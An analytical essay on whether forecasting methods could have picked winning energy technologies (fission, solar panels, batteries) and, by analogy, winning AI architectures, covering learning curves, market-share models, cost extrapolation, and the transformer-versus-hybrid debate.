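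Lang's falling curve would probably have flattened anyway. It begins with the small demonstration plants that Grubler, Koomey and Hultman objected to, and builders can save money by moving to full-sized reactors only once. Healey removed this effect of unit size from the data for several energy supply technologies and found substantially lower learning rates. Lang's $349 is also about half what General Electric charged for Oyster Creek, adjusted for inflation, and that price was already below cost. American reactors would very likely have been cheaper without the new rules, but not ten times cheaper.

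### Cases that could break the size explanation

Small size was not enough to make fuel cells succeed. A fuel cell makes electricity from hydrogen or natural gas without burning it, and some are small enough for a house. *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve Analyses* includes them among eight technologies that American governments promoted. In Japan, which tried hardest to promote them, household fuel cells cost about ¥3 million when they went on sale in 2009 and about ¥1 million a decade later. The Japanese government wanted 1.4 million of them in homes by 2020, but fewer than 400,000 were installed.

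So the cost fell, as the size explanation predicts, but few people bought them. A household fuel cell needs a gas supply and competes with the family's existing grid connection and boiler. Hydrogen cars have a worse problem, because there are hardly any filling stations for them. Wilson and colleagues list access to infrastructure among the conditions for a small technology to spread. Solar heating collectors are also small and factory-made, but in the United States they lost to cheap gas.

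Wind power became cheap even though manufacturers steadily made turbines bigger, from tens of kilowatts to several megawatts. Malhotra told Roberts that early turbines varied a lot from place to place, and that manufacturers later settled on standard platforms with small local changes. Whether a product is standardized and made on a production line may therefore matter more than its size.

South Korea is the strongest evidence that building large reactors doesn't inevitably raise costs. Its reactors are as large as American ones, but by Lang's figures they cost around $2,000 per kilowatt, about half the American level. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite other research which found that costs in Japan stayed stable from 1980 to 2011, and that French costs fell when the same firm built the same model repeatedly. They also warn that independently checked data from Asia are scarce.

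It may still limit how much the cost can fall. South Korea's 33% rate is per doubling of world capacity, which has doubled only about twice since the country began building, so its costs would have fallen by a little over half. By comparison, the cost of solar panels fell by 96% in 32 years. South Korea's rate is only 12% when measured against its own capacity, which doubled more often.

Several companies now hope to solve the problem with smaller reactors. Stewart (2022) estimated that their costs could run 10% to 11% above the median overrun, compared with 16% to 24% for large reactors. But the smaller designs usually did not have a lower median cost. They would also lose economies of scale, and making up for that loss probably requires a factory with many orders.

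### What the levelized cost leaves out

Schmidt called solar the cheapest source of electricity, but only by levelized cost and without counting the cost of integrating it into the grid. Panels produce nothing at night and little on dark winter days, so a grid that relies on them also needs storage, long power lines or other plants on standby. The problem grows with solar's share, because panels in the same region produce most of their power during the same hours, which lowers the value of that power. The earlier illustrative levelized costs of $68 per megawatt-hour for solar and $106 for a reactor therefore overstate solar's advantage.

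Cheaper batteries have made this objection much weaker. In 2010 a lithium-ion battery pack cost more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour of capacity. By late 2025 Ember put the cost of a complete grid battery, including installation, at about $125 per kilowatt-hour outside China and the United States. If the battery lasts 15 years and delivers 85% of its capacity once a day, and investors require a 7% return, storage costs about $44 per megawatt-hour delivered. With a battery cost of $1,000 per kilowatt-hour, the same storage would have cost about $350 per megawatt-hour.

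If half of a solar plant's output goes through such a battery for use in the evening and at night, the average cost rises from $68 to about $95, including the electricity lost in storage. That is still below the reactor's $106 before fuel. American batteries are more expensive, and at a battery price of $200 per kilowatt-hour, solar with storage would cost about as much as the reactor. Battery cells are also small, identical products made in very large factories, so their fall in price is further evidence for the size explanation.

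Batteries are an expensive way to store summer solar power for the winter. A battery that discharged only ten times a year would cost about $1,600 for each megawatt-hour it delivered, because the owner would have to recover the same investment from very little electricity. This hardly matters in sunny places near the equator, but in northern Europe, where a panel produces several times as much in June as in December, it remains a strong argument for having wind, hydroelectric dams or reactors as well.

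## Whether any forecasting method could have picked the winner

In 1952 the Paley Commission, which published Putnam's chapter on solar heating, expected American energy use to grow by 3% a year until 1975. It grew by 3.1% a year. But the Commission's projections included no nuclear power, and the index of its report has only two references to atomic energy. A forecaster could accurately predict how much energy a country would use and still have little idea which technologies would supply it.

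### Totals and their parts

Landsberg, an economist at Resources for the Future, checked the Commission's projections 35 years later. The Commission had assumed that energy use would rise exactly as fast as the economy, with no improvement in efficiency. The economy grew faster than the Commission expected but used energy slightly more efficiently, so the two errors nearly cancelled out.

Its forecasts for individual fuels were of mixed accuracy. Use of natural gas more than tripled, as it expected. Electricity sales, which it expected to at least triple, rose about fivefold. Coal use fell short of the forecast because households switched to oil and gas and railways switched to diesel. Leaving out nuclear power did little harm to the forecast for 1975, when reactors supplied about 9% of American electricity, but it would have mattered more in a forecast for 2000, when they supplied a fifth.

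Over longer periods, most forecasters also got total energy use wrong. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared forecasts of American energy use in 2000 with the actual figure of about 103 exajoules.

| Forecast | Method | Exajoules in 2000 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963 | Trends and judgement, sector by sector | 141 | +37% |
| Dupree and West, just before the 1973 oil embargo | Steady growth of 3.6% a year | 201 | +95% |
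| Dupree, 1975 | The same, revised for higher prices and new policies | 172 | +67% |
| Lovins, 1976 | Engineering estimates of possible efficiency | About 103 | Almost none |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | Statistical model of prices and the economy | 168 | +63% |

A single accurate forecast can be misleading. The 1963 forecast was almost exactly right for 1980, but only because energy use grew faster than expected in the 1960s and slower after the embargo. Anyone who checked it in 1980 would have had good reason to trust the method. Hudson and Jorgenson assumed roughly the right oil and electricity prices for 2000 but were still 63% too high, because their model could not represent the more efficient equipment that people would invent and buy.

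Amory Lovins got the total right and the parts wrong. His scenario for 2000 had 26% of energy coming from renewable sources and none from reactors. The actual shares were about 7% and 8%. (Craig and colleagues give 22% for nuclear, but their actual shares add up to 114%.)

Experts at the time disagreed about which forecasts were good, and their judgments mostly reflected which kind of energy they preferred. Craig and colleagues describe a survey in which nearly 200 energy specialists graded the main studies of the 1970s. Those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave Lovins's analysis an E, the lowest grade, while those who favoured conservation and renewables gave it an A−.

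In the late 1970s the California Energy Commission correctly predicted that electricity demand would grow more slowly. It had noticed that nearly every home in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning, so the electricity used for it could not keep growing as before. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr had instead extended the past growth in electricity's share of the country's energy, and predicted that it would reach 50% by 2000. The actual share was 33%. Checking how many homes still lacked air conditioning could have corrected the demand forecasts that made nuclear power look so necessary, but it could not have shown which kind of power station would be cheapest.

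### How often technology forecasts come true

Few researchers have measured the accuracy of technology forecasts, and fewer still have studied forecasts of more than ten years. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reviews the existing studies. Fye and colleagues found in 2013 that 38% to 39% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. They allowed a margin of 30% of the forecast period, so a forecast of "in twenty years" had to be right to within six years. A forecast that named the right technology but missed the date by more than the margin counted as a failure.

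Richard Albright reviewed forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 and found that about 80% of those on computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. This is encouraging for anyone forecasting computers, but most of those forecasts were about what people would be able to do, not which of several competing designs would make it possible.

Kott and Perconti's own test has the same limitation. They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and asked ten US Army scientists to score them. A forecast counted as true if, by 2020, someone had built and tested a working system, put one on sale, or used one even experimentally. Accuracy was high, especially for technologies that handle information. But suppose someone in 1950 had forecast light-water reactors, breeders, solar panels and fusion power stations for 1975. By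 this rule only the fusion forecast would be wrong, although breeders and solar panels supplied almost no electricity that year.

### Market-share curves

In the 1970s, researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria developed a method that did forecast which energy source would lead. Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, treated wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power as products competing for one market. If a source has a share f of the market, its odds are f ÷ (1 − f), its own share divided by everyone else's. In data going back to 1860, they found that the logarithm of a growing source's odds rose along a straight line:

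log(f ÷ (1 − f)) = a + b × t

Here t is the year, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The odds therefore multiply by the same factor every year, and the share follows an S-shaped curve. When several sources compete, the oldest one that is still growing gets whatever share of the market the others leave, and eventually starts to decline. Worldwide, a source took about a hundred years to go from 1% of the market to 50%.

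They tested the method by fitting it only to data from 1900 to 1920 and predicting the next fifty years. The largest error was about seven percentage points, for natural gas at the end of the period. This was impressive, but no new source became important during those fifty years. The method cannot predict when a new source will arrive, and it needs data from some years of growth to predict how fast the source will spread.

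Nuclear power had only just passed 1% of world energy, so Marchetti and Nakicenovic had to estimate how fast it would grow from its progress so far and official building plans. They combined solar energy and fusion, assumed the two would start in 2000 and grow as fast as nuclear power, and concluded that both would play a negligible role for fifty years.

*Energy in a Finite World* (McDonald, 1981), a summary of IIASA's seven-year energy study, illustrates how much depends on these assumptions. In its example, nuclear power reaches 1% of world energy in 1970, solar reaches 1% in 2000, and both then spread at the same speed. By 2030 nuclear has about 40% and solar about 7%.

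A short calculation gives almost the same answer. Suppose each source starts with odds of 1 to 99, and its odds double every ten years. By 2030, nuclear power's odds have doubled six times to 64 to 99, a share of 39%. Solar's have doubled three times to 8 to 99, a share of 7.5%. Nuclear power ends up with the larger share because it started thirty years earlier. The calculation does not use the cost of either source.

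Marchetti and Nakicenovic's figure of 6% for nuclear power in 2000 was about right. McDonald had written that once a source passed 2% or 3%, only a new competitor could change its course, but nuclear power's share of world energy fell after 2000. Devezas (2008) reports that at the end of the century oil supplied about 37% of the world's energy, compared with the 25% Marchetti had predicted, and gas supplied about 25%, compared with a predicted 52%. In McDonald's example coal falls to 2% by 2030, but it still generated a third of the world's electricity in 2025.

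Solar power started later than IIASA assumed and then grew much faster. Its odds in the world electricity market doubled about every three years between 2015 and 2025. (McDonald did expect smaller markets to change faster than the whole energy market.)

IIASA's main scenarios came from computer models of supply and demand. In the high-growth scenario, nuclear power supplied 23% of the world's energy in 2030. McDonald insists that the scenarios were not predictions, so they should not be scored as forecasts, but we can still learn from the reasons for nuclear power's large share.

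IIASA wanted an energy source that could replace fossil fuels permanently. Ordinary reactors might use up the good uranium by 2030, but with breeders the same uranium could yield about a hundred times the energy in all fossil fuels. There was also enough sunlight for large solar plants, but building enough of them over a century might take as much concrete each year as the world produced in 1975. IIASA expected small solar systems to play only a supporting role. It also used the market-share curves as a guide when limiting how quickly a new source could replace an old one in its models, so the scenarios were not independent evidence for what the curves had shown.

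Craig and colleagues describe how Keepin, a visiting scholar at IIASA, later reproduced the scenario results almost exactly using a hand calculator and some of the study's main assumptions. The elaborate models had added very little to what the analysts already believed about each source.

### Extrapolating costs

Farmer and Lafond extrapolate costs instead of market shares. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

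log cost next year = log cost this year + drift + shock

The drift is the average yearly change, and the shock is the rest of that year's change. For solar panels the drift was −0.10, a fall of about 10% a year. A shock's effect lasts unless later shocks offset it. If a silicon shortage makes panels more expensive this year, next year's change starts from the higher price.

To forecast the cost τ years ahead, the method takes the average drift over the last m years and assumes that it will continue. The expected squared error, measured in logarithms, is:

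K² × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term in the brackets grows because shocks accumulate. The second is there because the drift is only an estimate, and a small mistake in the yearly rate adds up over time. With ten years of data, the brackets come to 7.5 for a forecast five years ahead and 60 for one twenty years ahead, so the typical error is nearly three times as large. Most of the error at twenty years comes from not knowing the true trend. (The full version also allows for K being an estimate, and for the tendency of good years to follow good years and bad years to follow bad ones.)

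Farmer and Lafond then tested the method on past data for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. From each past date, they used only the previous five yearly changes in cost to forecast up to twenty years ahead. The errors in the 6,391 forecasts grew with time much as the formula predicts, once they allowed for runs of good and bad years. They chose the strength of that allowance to match the errors, so the size of the errors is not an independent test, but their steady growth is good evidence for the method. Using more past data also improved the forecasts, which suggests that cost trends are fairly stable.

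The choice of technologies made the test easier. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster in 1965 could not have known to drop nuclear electricity. The hindcasts therefore show that the method works for technologies that kept improving, but they are weaker evidence that forecasters can use it to identify those technologies in advance.

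### Models against experts

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared formulas like this one with forecasts collected from experts, testing how well each would have predicted the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The formulas' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than those of the experts, who were overconfident. The formulas' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*.

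This comparison covers at most ten years, during a period when clean energy was doing unusually well. Models and experts both overestimated costs in five of the six cases. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models are better in general.

Experts may also have reasons to be cautious in public. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that they "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in costs over ten years, even though solar costs have fallen that fast.

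Experts using large models have made the same mistake. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar plants would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, that is a fall of 80%, compared with 23% at the average projected rate. Many of the models assumed that the cost of solar plants could never fall below a set minimum, but it repeatedly did. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) notes that many projections for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic.

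Way and colleagues tested a version of Wright's law, in which cost depends on cumulative production instead of time. They used it to forecast the costs of solar, wind, batteries and electrolyzers, which use electricity to make hydrogen, from a series of past dates. Most later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell within the predicted ranges. A forecast published in 2010 using a simpler form of Wright's law was far closer to solar's 2020 cost than the big models' forecasts were.

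A forecaster using Wright's law still has to choose whose experience to count. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) finds that forecasts for electrolyzers can differ greatly at the same learning rate, depending on whether they assume that experience in one country or with one design helps the others. The choice also matters for South Korean reactors, whose learning rate looks much better when measured against world capacity than against the country's own.

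### What forecasters could have said in 1955, 1965, 1980 and 2000

Nobody could have used any of these formulas in 1955. Farmer and Lafond's method needs at least five yearly prices to estimate its own error, but solar cells had barely gone on sale and no utility had bought a reactor on commercial terms. Even someone who guessed that panels would get 10% cheaper every year would have expected them to take about 72 years to become 2,000 times cheaper, which was roughly the price gap between the first cells and the Oyster Creek reactor.

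A newer method might have given a hint. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes how Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex a technology is and how much each unit has to be customised, then estimated its learning rate from the answers. The resulting cost ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with the actual costs of wind power and two kinds of solar power. An engineer in 1955 could have seen that a solar cell was simpler than a reactor. But the same reasoning would have favoured rooftop solar heaters, and the experts in the modern test already knew that solar panels had become cheap.

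By 1965 the evidence pointed to fission, although some of that evidence was prices that manufacturers had set below cost. Better data would not have made the cost forecast accurate. Suppose a forecaster in the late 1960s had known the 24% learning rate that Lang later calculated for early reactors. They would have expected four more doublings of capacity to cut the cost to a third. It actually rose to 2.3 times its starting level, so the forecast would have been too low by a factor of seven. The forecaster would still have picked the right winner for 2000, when fission supplied far more electricity than the other three technologies.

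By 1980 it was clear that American reactor costs were rising and solar panel prices were falling. The table applies Farmer and Lafond's method to panel prices in 2015 dollars per watt. The average drift depends only on the first and last prices, because the yearly changes add up to the total change. The ranges should contain the actual price 95% of the time, but they use an estimate of solar's yearly shocks that nobody had before 2013.

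| Prices used | Forecast for | Central forecast | Range | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 and 1980 | 2001 | $0.73 | $0.06 to $9 | About $4 |
| 1980 and 2001 | 2012 | $1.40 | $0.27 to $7 | $1.08 |
| 1980 and 2001 | 2025 | $0.41 | $0.02 to $8 | About $0.08 |
| 1980 and 2013 | 2025 | $0.25 | $0.05 to $1.30 | About $0.08 |

The 1980 forecast was much too optimistic, and panels reached 73 cents more than a decade later than it predicted. Starting the trend in 1973 instead of 1956 would have made the forecast worse, with a central estimate of about 9 cents for 2001. The method would have been right to favour panels in the long run, but its range was too wide to be much help to a government choosing between panels and breeders. Within that range, panels could have transformed electricity supply or remained a product for satellites and remote telephones.

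In 2000 a forecaster could have done much better. Extrapolating from two decades of prices, they would have predicted that panels would cost about $1.40 a watt by 2012, close to the actual $1.08. Their prediction for 2025 would have been about five times too high, but even at that price panels would have been a small part of the cost of a solar plant.

Even then, panels were not the only technology getting cheaper. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of mirror-and-steam solar plants fell by about 7% a year, 3 points slower than the cost of panels. If electricity from those plants cost half as much as electricity from panels in 2000, panels would have needed about 23 years to catch up (ln 2 / 0.03), but they overtook the plants by the early 2010s. Geothermal electricity got cheaper very steadily, by about 5% a year, but it remains a minor source because few places have suitable hot rock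 near the surface.

The method could not be used to forecast fusion or breeders at any of the four dates. Fusion had no sales, and breeders had only a few government-funded plants of different designs. This gap is serious because many experts in 1955 and 1965 expected one of the two to win eventually.

### Costs fall only if someone buys

When Way and colleagues tested Wright's law on past data, they gave it the amount of solar capacity that people later installed, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. The IEA's 2009 projection for 2030 implied only 3.4 doublings of solar capacity, which would make panels 53% cheaper at a learning rate of 20%. Capacity actually doubled 6.6 times by 2025, which would make them 77% cheaper at the same rate. So even with the exact learning rate, a forecaster who trusted the IEA's projection would have predicted panel costs about twice as high as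 one who foresaw the actual growth.

Extrapolating cost over time avoids this step but assumes that buyers will keep coming. Space agencies, owners of remote equipment, and then the Japanese, German and Chinese governments sustained demand for solar panels. Without that demand, costs would probably have fallen more slowly or stopped falling. Nobody in 1980 could have predicted Germany's renewable energy law of 2000 from a price chart.

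Sales are also harder to extrapolate than costs. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond noted that solar energy could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if it kept growing at its past rate. They contrasted this with an IEA scenario, meant to be favourable to renewables, in which solar panels supplied 16% of electricity by 2050. Solar power supplied 8.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, already more than half the IEA scenario's figure for 2050. Its share of all energy was even smaller, so the 20% extrapolation is going to be far too high.

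### The forecasts people remember

People remember forecasts that failed badly. "Too cheap to meter" is famous, but few people have heard of the Atomic Energy Commission's 1962 forecast for 1980, which was within 25% of the actual figure. Suppose that half of 100 forecasts come true, and that people remember one in four of the failures but only one in twenty of the successes. They will remember about 15 forecasts, more than 80% of them wrong. If they judge by those, they will think forecasting is almost hopeless, although half of the 100 forecasts were right.

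The bias can also make forecasts look better than they were. In 2014, newspapers praised Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions as highly accurate, but Kott and Perconti know of no study that counted how many came true. Researchers who test forecasting formulas can make a similar mistake. Way and colleagues chose solar, wind, batteries and electrolyzers partly because their costs had fallen strongly and the data were good. A fairer test of whether Wright's law could have picked the winner would start with every energy technology that had a price in 1980, including those since forgotten.

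## Forecasts of which AI architecture would win

People who forecast which AI architecture will win have relied mostly on test scores and their own theories of intelligence, because architectures have no measure like solar's price per watt to extrapolate. They have been badly wrong before. The transformer has dominated language models for most of the period since 2017. People now disagree about whether another architecture has already succeeded it, partly because they disagree about what would count as a successor.

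### How attention works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token from the earlier ones. Its architecture determines how information from the earlier tokens reaches the prediction. Before 2017 the usual choice was a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size. Raschka explains in *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs* that these networks struggled with long passages because the summary could hold only limited information.

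*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Ashish Vaswani, Illia Polosukhin and six colleagues, introduced the transformer, which dropped the running summary. For every token, the model computes a query, which describes the information that would be useful at that point, a key, which describes the information the token can supply, and a value, which is the information itself. It multiplies the current query by each earlier key to get a score, then turns the scores into weights:

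weight of a token = e^score ÷ (the sum of e^score over all the tokens so far)

In "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", suppose the scores for "it" are 2 for "trophy", 1 for "suitcase" and 0 for "because", ignoring the other words. The weights are then 67%, 24% and 9%, so the model's description of "it" comes mostly from "trophy".

The model compares each token with itself and every token before it. A text of n tokens therefore takes n × (n + 1) ÷ 2 comparisons, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 2 million for 2,000, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the work. A million tokens take about 500 billion comparisons, and the model repeats them in every layer. It also has to store the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. This matters little for a short question, where most of the computation happens elsewhere in the model, but a great deal for a coding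 agent that reads an entire repository.

Linear attention avoids the comparisons by going back to a memory of fixed size, a table S that the model updates with each token:

new S = γ × old S + value × key

The factor γ is a little below 1, so older entries fade. Each token now takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, but all the entries share one table, so the model may not be able to recover an exact phone number from a hundred pages earlier. State-space models such as Mamba use nearly the same formula, derived from control theory. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) describes the two kinds side by side. In the simplest linear version γ is fixed, while in newer recurrent layers it changes with each token. Engineers can also keep attention but restrict it to a sliding window of recent tokens or to the most relevant tokens (sparse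 attention).

Diffusion language models and world models could win without displacing attention, because engineers can build either one out of transformer layers. A diffusion language model starts with masked or random text and revises many positions at once over several rounds, instead of writing from left to right. A world model predicts how a situation will change, for example what a video will show next, so that a system can plan.

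### Three earlier contests

In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved that networks with a single trainable layer could not do some simple tasks.

The easiest example of a task a perceptron can't do is to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. A perceptron gives each input a weight and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. With both inputs off, the total is 0, so the threshold must be at least 0. Each weight must exceed the threshold by itself, so the two together also exceed it, and the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on.

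A second layer solves this problem, but in 1969 nobody had a good way to train one. Minsky and Papert wrote that their "intuitive judgment" was that extending the method to more layers would be sterile. They also asked others to test that judgment, a request most readers forgot. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train several layers, and in 2012 a deep neural network won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Minsky and Papert's forecast was wrong, although their proof was correct. Even so, someone who predicted in 1969 that neural networks would fail would have looked right for most of the next forty years.

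Japan's government backed a different paradigm, logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions. Given the rule that every reactor needs fuel and the fact that Calder Hall is a reactor, the computer can conclude that Calder Hall needs fuel. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers based on this approach. The engineers planned machines that would perform at least 100 million such steps a second, and hoped they would translate languages and hold conversations. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that Japan could come to dominate computing. The United States, Britain and the European Community started large programmes in response to the Japanese project.

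By 1992 the project had spent about ¥54 billion, or roughly $400 million. It had built parallel machines with hundreds of processors that came close to the lower end of the speed target. But ordinary processors had improved so quickly that few customers wanted specialized ones, and people still had to write the rules by hand. The ministry gave the software away. The systems that eventually translated and conversed well were neural networks trained on text.

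The third contest was between machine learning and copying the brain. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a copy of it on a computer. They thought it could be possible before the middle of the century if modelling the electrical behaviour of neurons was enough, a forecast that is still open.

Robin Hanson went further in *The Age of Em* (2016) and expected emulations to come before any other kind of human-level AI. He had asked AI researchers how far their own fields had come in twenty years, and they typically said 5% to 10% of the way to human ability. At that pace, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries, whereas Hanson expected emulation within about a century.

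Brain emulation now looks very unlikely to win. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has more than 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram alone is not enough to make a working copy of a brain. Language models improved far faster than Hanson extrapolated. The Chinese company MiniMax reports in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) that its M2.7 model scored 94% on the 2026 edition of AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students.

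### The wager on attention

In 2022 Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and Jonathan Frankle, then a professor at Harvard, made a public bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" would still hold the best results in most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that it would, and Rush bet against him.

That October, Potts (2022) asked Rush about the wager in *Podcast episode: Sasha Rush*, and Rush expected to lose. Rush had become interested in S4, an early state-space model, but thought that companies training very large models have to plan years ahead and so avoid major changes. Hardware makers might also design chips around the transformer, which would entrench it further. Rush took the no side partly to show faith that a small laboratory could still come up with something new. Potts also raised diffusion, and Rush was not sure that a diffusion model made mostly of transformer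 blocks would count as a different architecture.

The wager falls due in less than four weeks, and forecasts on two prediction sites differ widely. On Metaculus (2024), the forecast chance that transformers would still lead most language benchmarks on that date was 98% in October 2025, based on 19 forecasters, up from 72% a year earlier. Traders in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market on the wager itself, gave the transformer a 64% chance in April 2026, up from 56% the previous August.

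Some of the gap may come from the six months between the two figures, the small number of participants and the weak incentives of play money. The wording probably matters too. A Manifold trader asked whether a hybrid such as Jamba, an early mixture of attention and Mamba layers, would count. The reply was a qualified yes, but its example was a transformer with a search tool attached, which is a much easier case.

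### What the hybrid models have shown

Architectures without attention have not yet had a serious trial at large scale. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that Mamba and two similar designs have stayed below 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and that there is little evidence they handle long texts. The main challenge to the pure transformer comes from hybrid models, which do most of their processing in layers that need less computation and keep a few full-attention layers to look up exact details.

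| Model | Released | Layers that combine information across tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01 | January 2025 | One full-attention layer for every seven linear ones |
| MiniMax-M2 | October 2025 | 62 full-attention layers and no others |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (NVIDIA) | December 2025 | Mostly Mamba-2, with a few full-attention layers |
| Qwen3.5 flagship (Alibaba) | Early 2026 | 45 linear, 15 full attention |
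| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 69 linear, 24 full attention |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Alibaba) | August 2026 | Three linear layers for every full-attention one, which became sparse late in training |

The Qwen3.5 counts come from *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026).

Several teams settled on about three linear layers to one full-attention layer. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes the test by Moonshot's researchers that supports this ratio. They scored each mixture by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pure attention did worst, at 5.77. A ratio of three to one scored 5.65, one to one 5.66 and seven to one 5.70. The scores differ by only about 2%, so compute mattered as much as quality in choosing the ratio. The one-to-one model was just as good but needed twice as many full-attention layers, which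 take more compute.

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports a broader comparison. The team trained three 25-billion-parameter models on the same amount of text and tested them on nine benchmarks. The full-attention model averaged 49.9, a hybrid with sliding windows 51.2, and a hybrid with linear layers 53.8. The linear hybrid beat full attention on every benchmark except one of the two coding tests. Its linear layers use a refinement of the simple formula. Before writing to the table, the model checks what is already stored for that key and writes only the difference, so repeated information does not pile up. The training texts were at most 32,000 tokens long, so the comparison provides little evidence about performance on very long documents.

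NVIDIA's reports emphasise speed. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that its smallest hybrid produces 3.3 times as much output per second as a Qwen transformer of the same size. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter hybrid that is about as accurate as other leading open models. It generated text 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1 and 4.8 times as fast as Kimi K2.6, but only 1.6 times as fast as the Qwen3.5 flagship, which is also a hybrid. This suggests that the architecture accounts for much of the gain. But NVIDIA ran its model on its own software and the others on a different program, which may have exaggerated the difference.

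### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax built one of the first large hybrids and then abandoned the approach. Sun, who led the team that did the initial training, explains why in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The earlier hybrid matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, and the team found only at larger scale that it was clearly worse at problems that take several steps of reasoning. The team devised new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it passed them, but could not tell whether the tests would still predict real performance in a bigger model.

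For M2 the team tried sliding windows instead of linear layers. The scores below are from *The MiniMax-M2 Series*:

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding the most common words in 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| The same in 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |
| Translating into English with a grammar book in the prompt | 60 | 45 |
| Fixing bugs in real software (SWE-verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
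| Customer service for a shop (τ²-Bench retail) | 62.3 | 67.5 |

These results conflict with Qwen's less than they seem to. Both teams found that hybrids did well on shorter texts, and the large losses came at lengths Qwen's comparison did not cover. MiniMax also made its sliding-window hybrids by converting a model already trained with full attention, while Qwen trained its hybrids from the start. Sun thinks the converted model's ways of retrieving information developed early in training and that later training could hardly change them. MiniMax's first hybrid also used the seven-to-one ratio that did slightly worse in Moonshot's test. So the M2 experiments are good evidence against low-compute conversions, but weaker evidence against hybrids in general.

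Sun also objected that the software for linear attention was immature. It was too sensitive to low-precision arithmetic and lacked good ways to reuse earlier work on a repeated prompt or to draft several tokens at once. Within a year, other companies had workable answers to all three problems. Moonshot contributed code for reusing work on repeated prompts when it released K3. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that a four-bit version of NVIDIA's hybrid kept a median of 99.6% of its accuracy, and that the model also drafts tokens ahead.

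MiniMax has since changed course again. In May 2026 it previewed M3, which uses sparse attention. Hugging Face's *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) repeats the company's claim that, at a million tokens, M3 processes the prompt 9.7 times faster and generates the answer 15.6 times faster. M3 still compares queries with keys, but far fewer of them, so few would deny that it is a transformer.

### Whether a hybrid is a transformer

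Kimi K3 is harder to classify because the answer depends on whether linear attention counts as attention. Full attention makes up 26% of the layers that combine information across tokens, so Kimi K3 is not a transformer under a simple-majority rule. Counting linear attention raises the share to 100%, which would make it a transformer.

Two other Manifold markets have written rules, and they treat hybrids differently. *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* counts an architecture as no longer a transformer only if the change is as large as the one from recurrent networks to transformers, so every model in the table of hybrids would probably still count as a transformer. The market stood at 97% in December 2025, shortly before it was due to close.

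Manifold's prediction market *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* stood at 44% in February 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Under the market's rules, a model is a transformer if attention does more than half of the mixing of information between tokens. Linear attention counts towards that share, but state-space layers do not. Kimi K3 would therefore qualify, while Nemotron, which is mostly Mamba-2, probably would not. Yet linear attention and state-space layers follow nearly the same formula, so a forecaster could understand the technology perfectly and still lose because of what a company called its layers.

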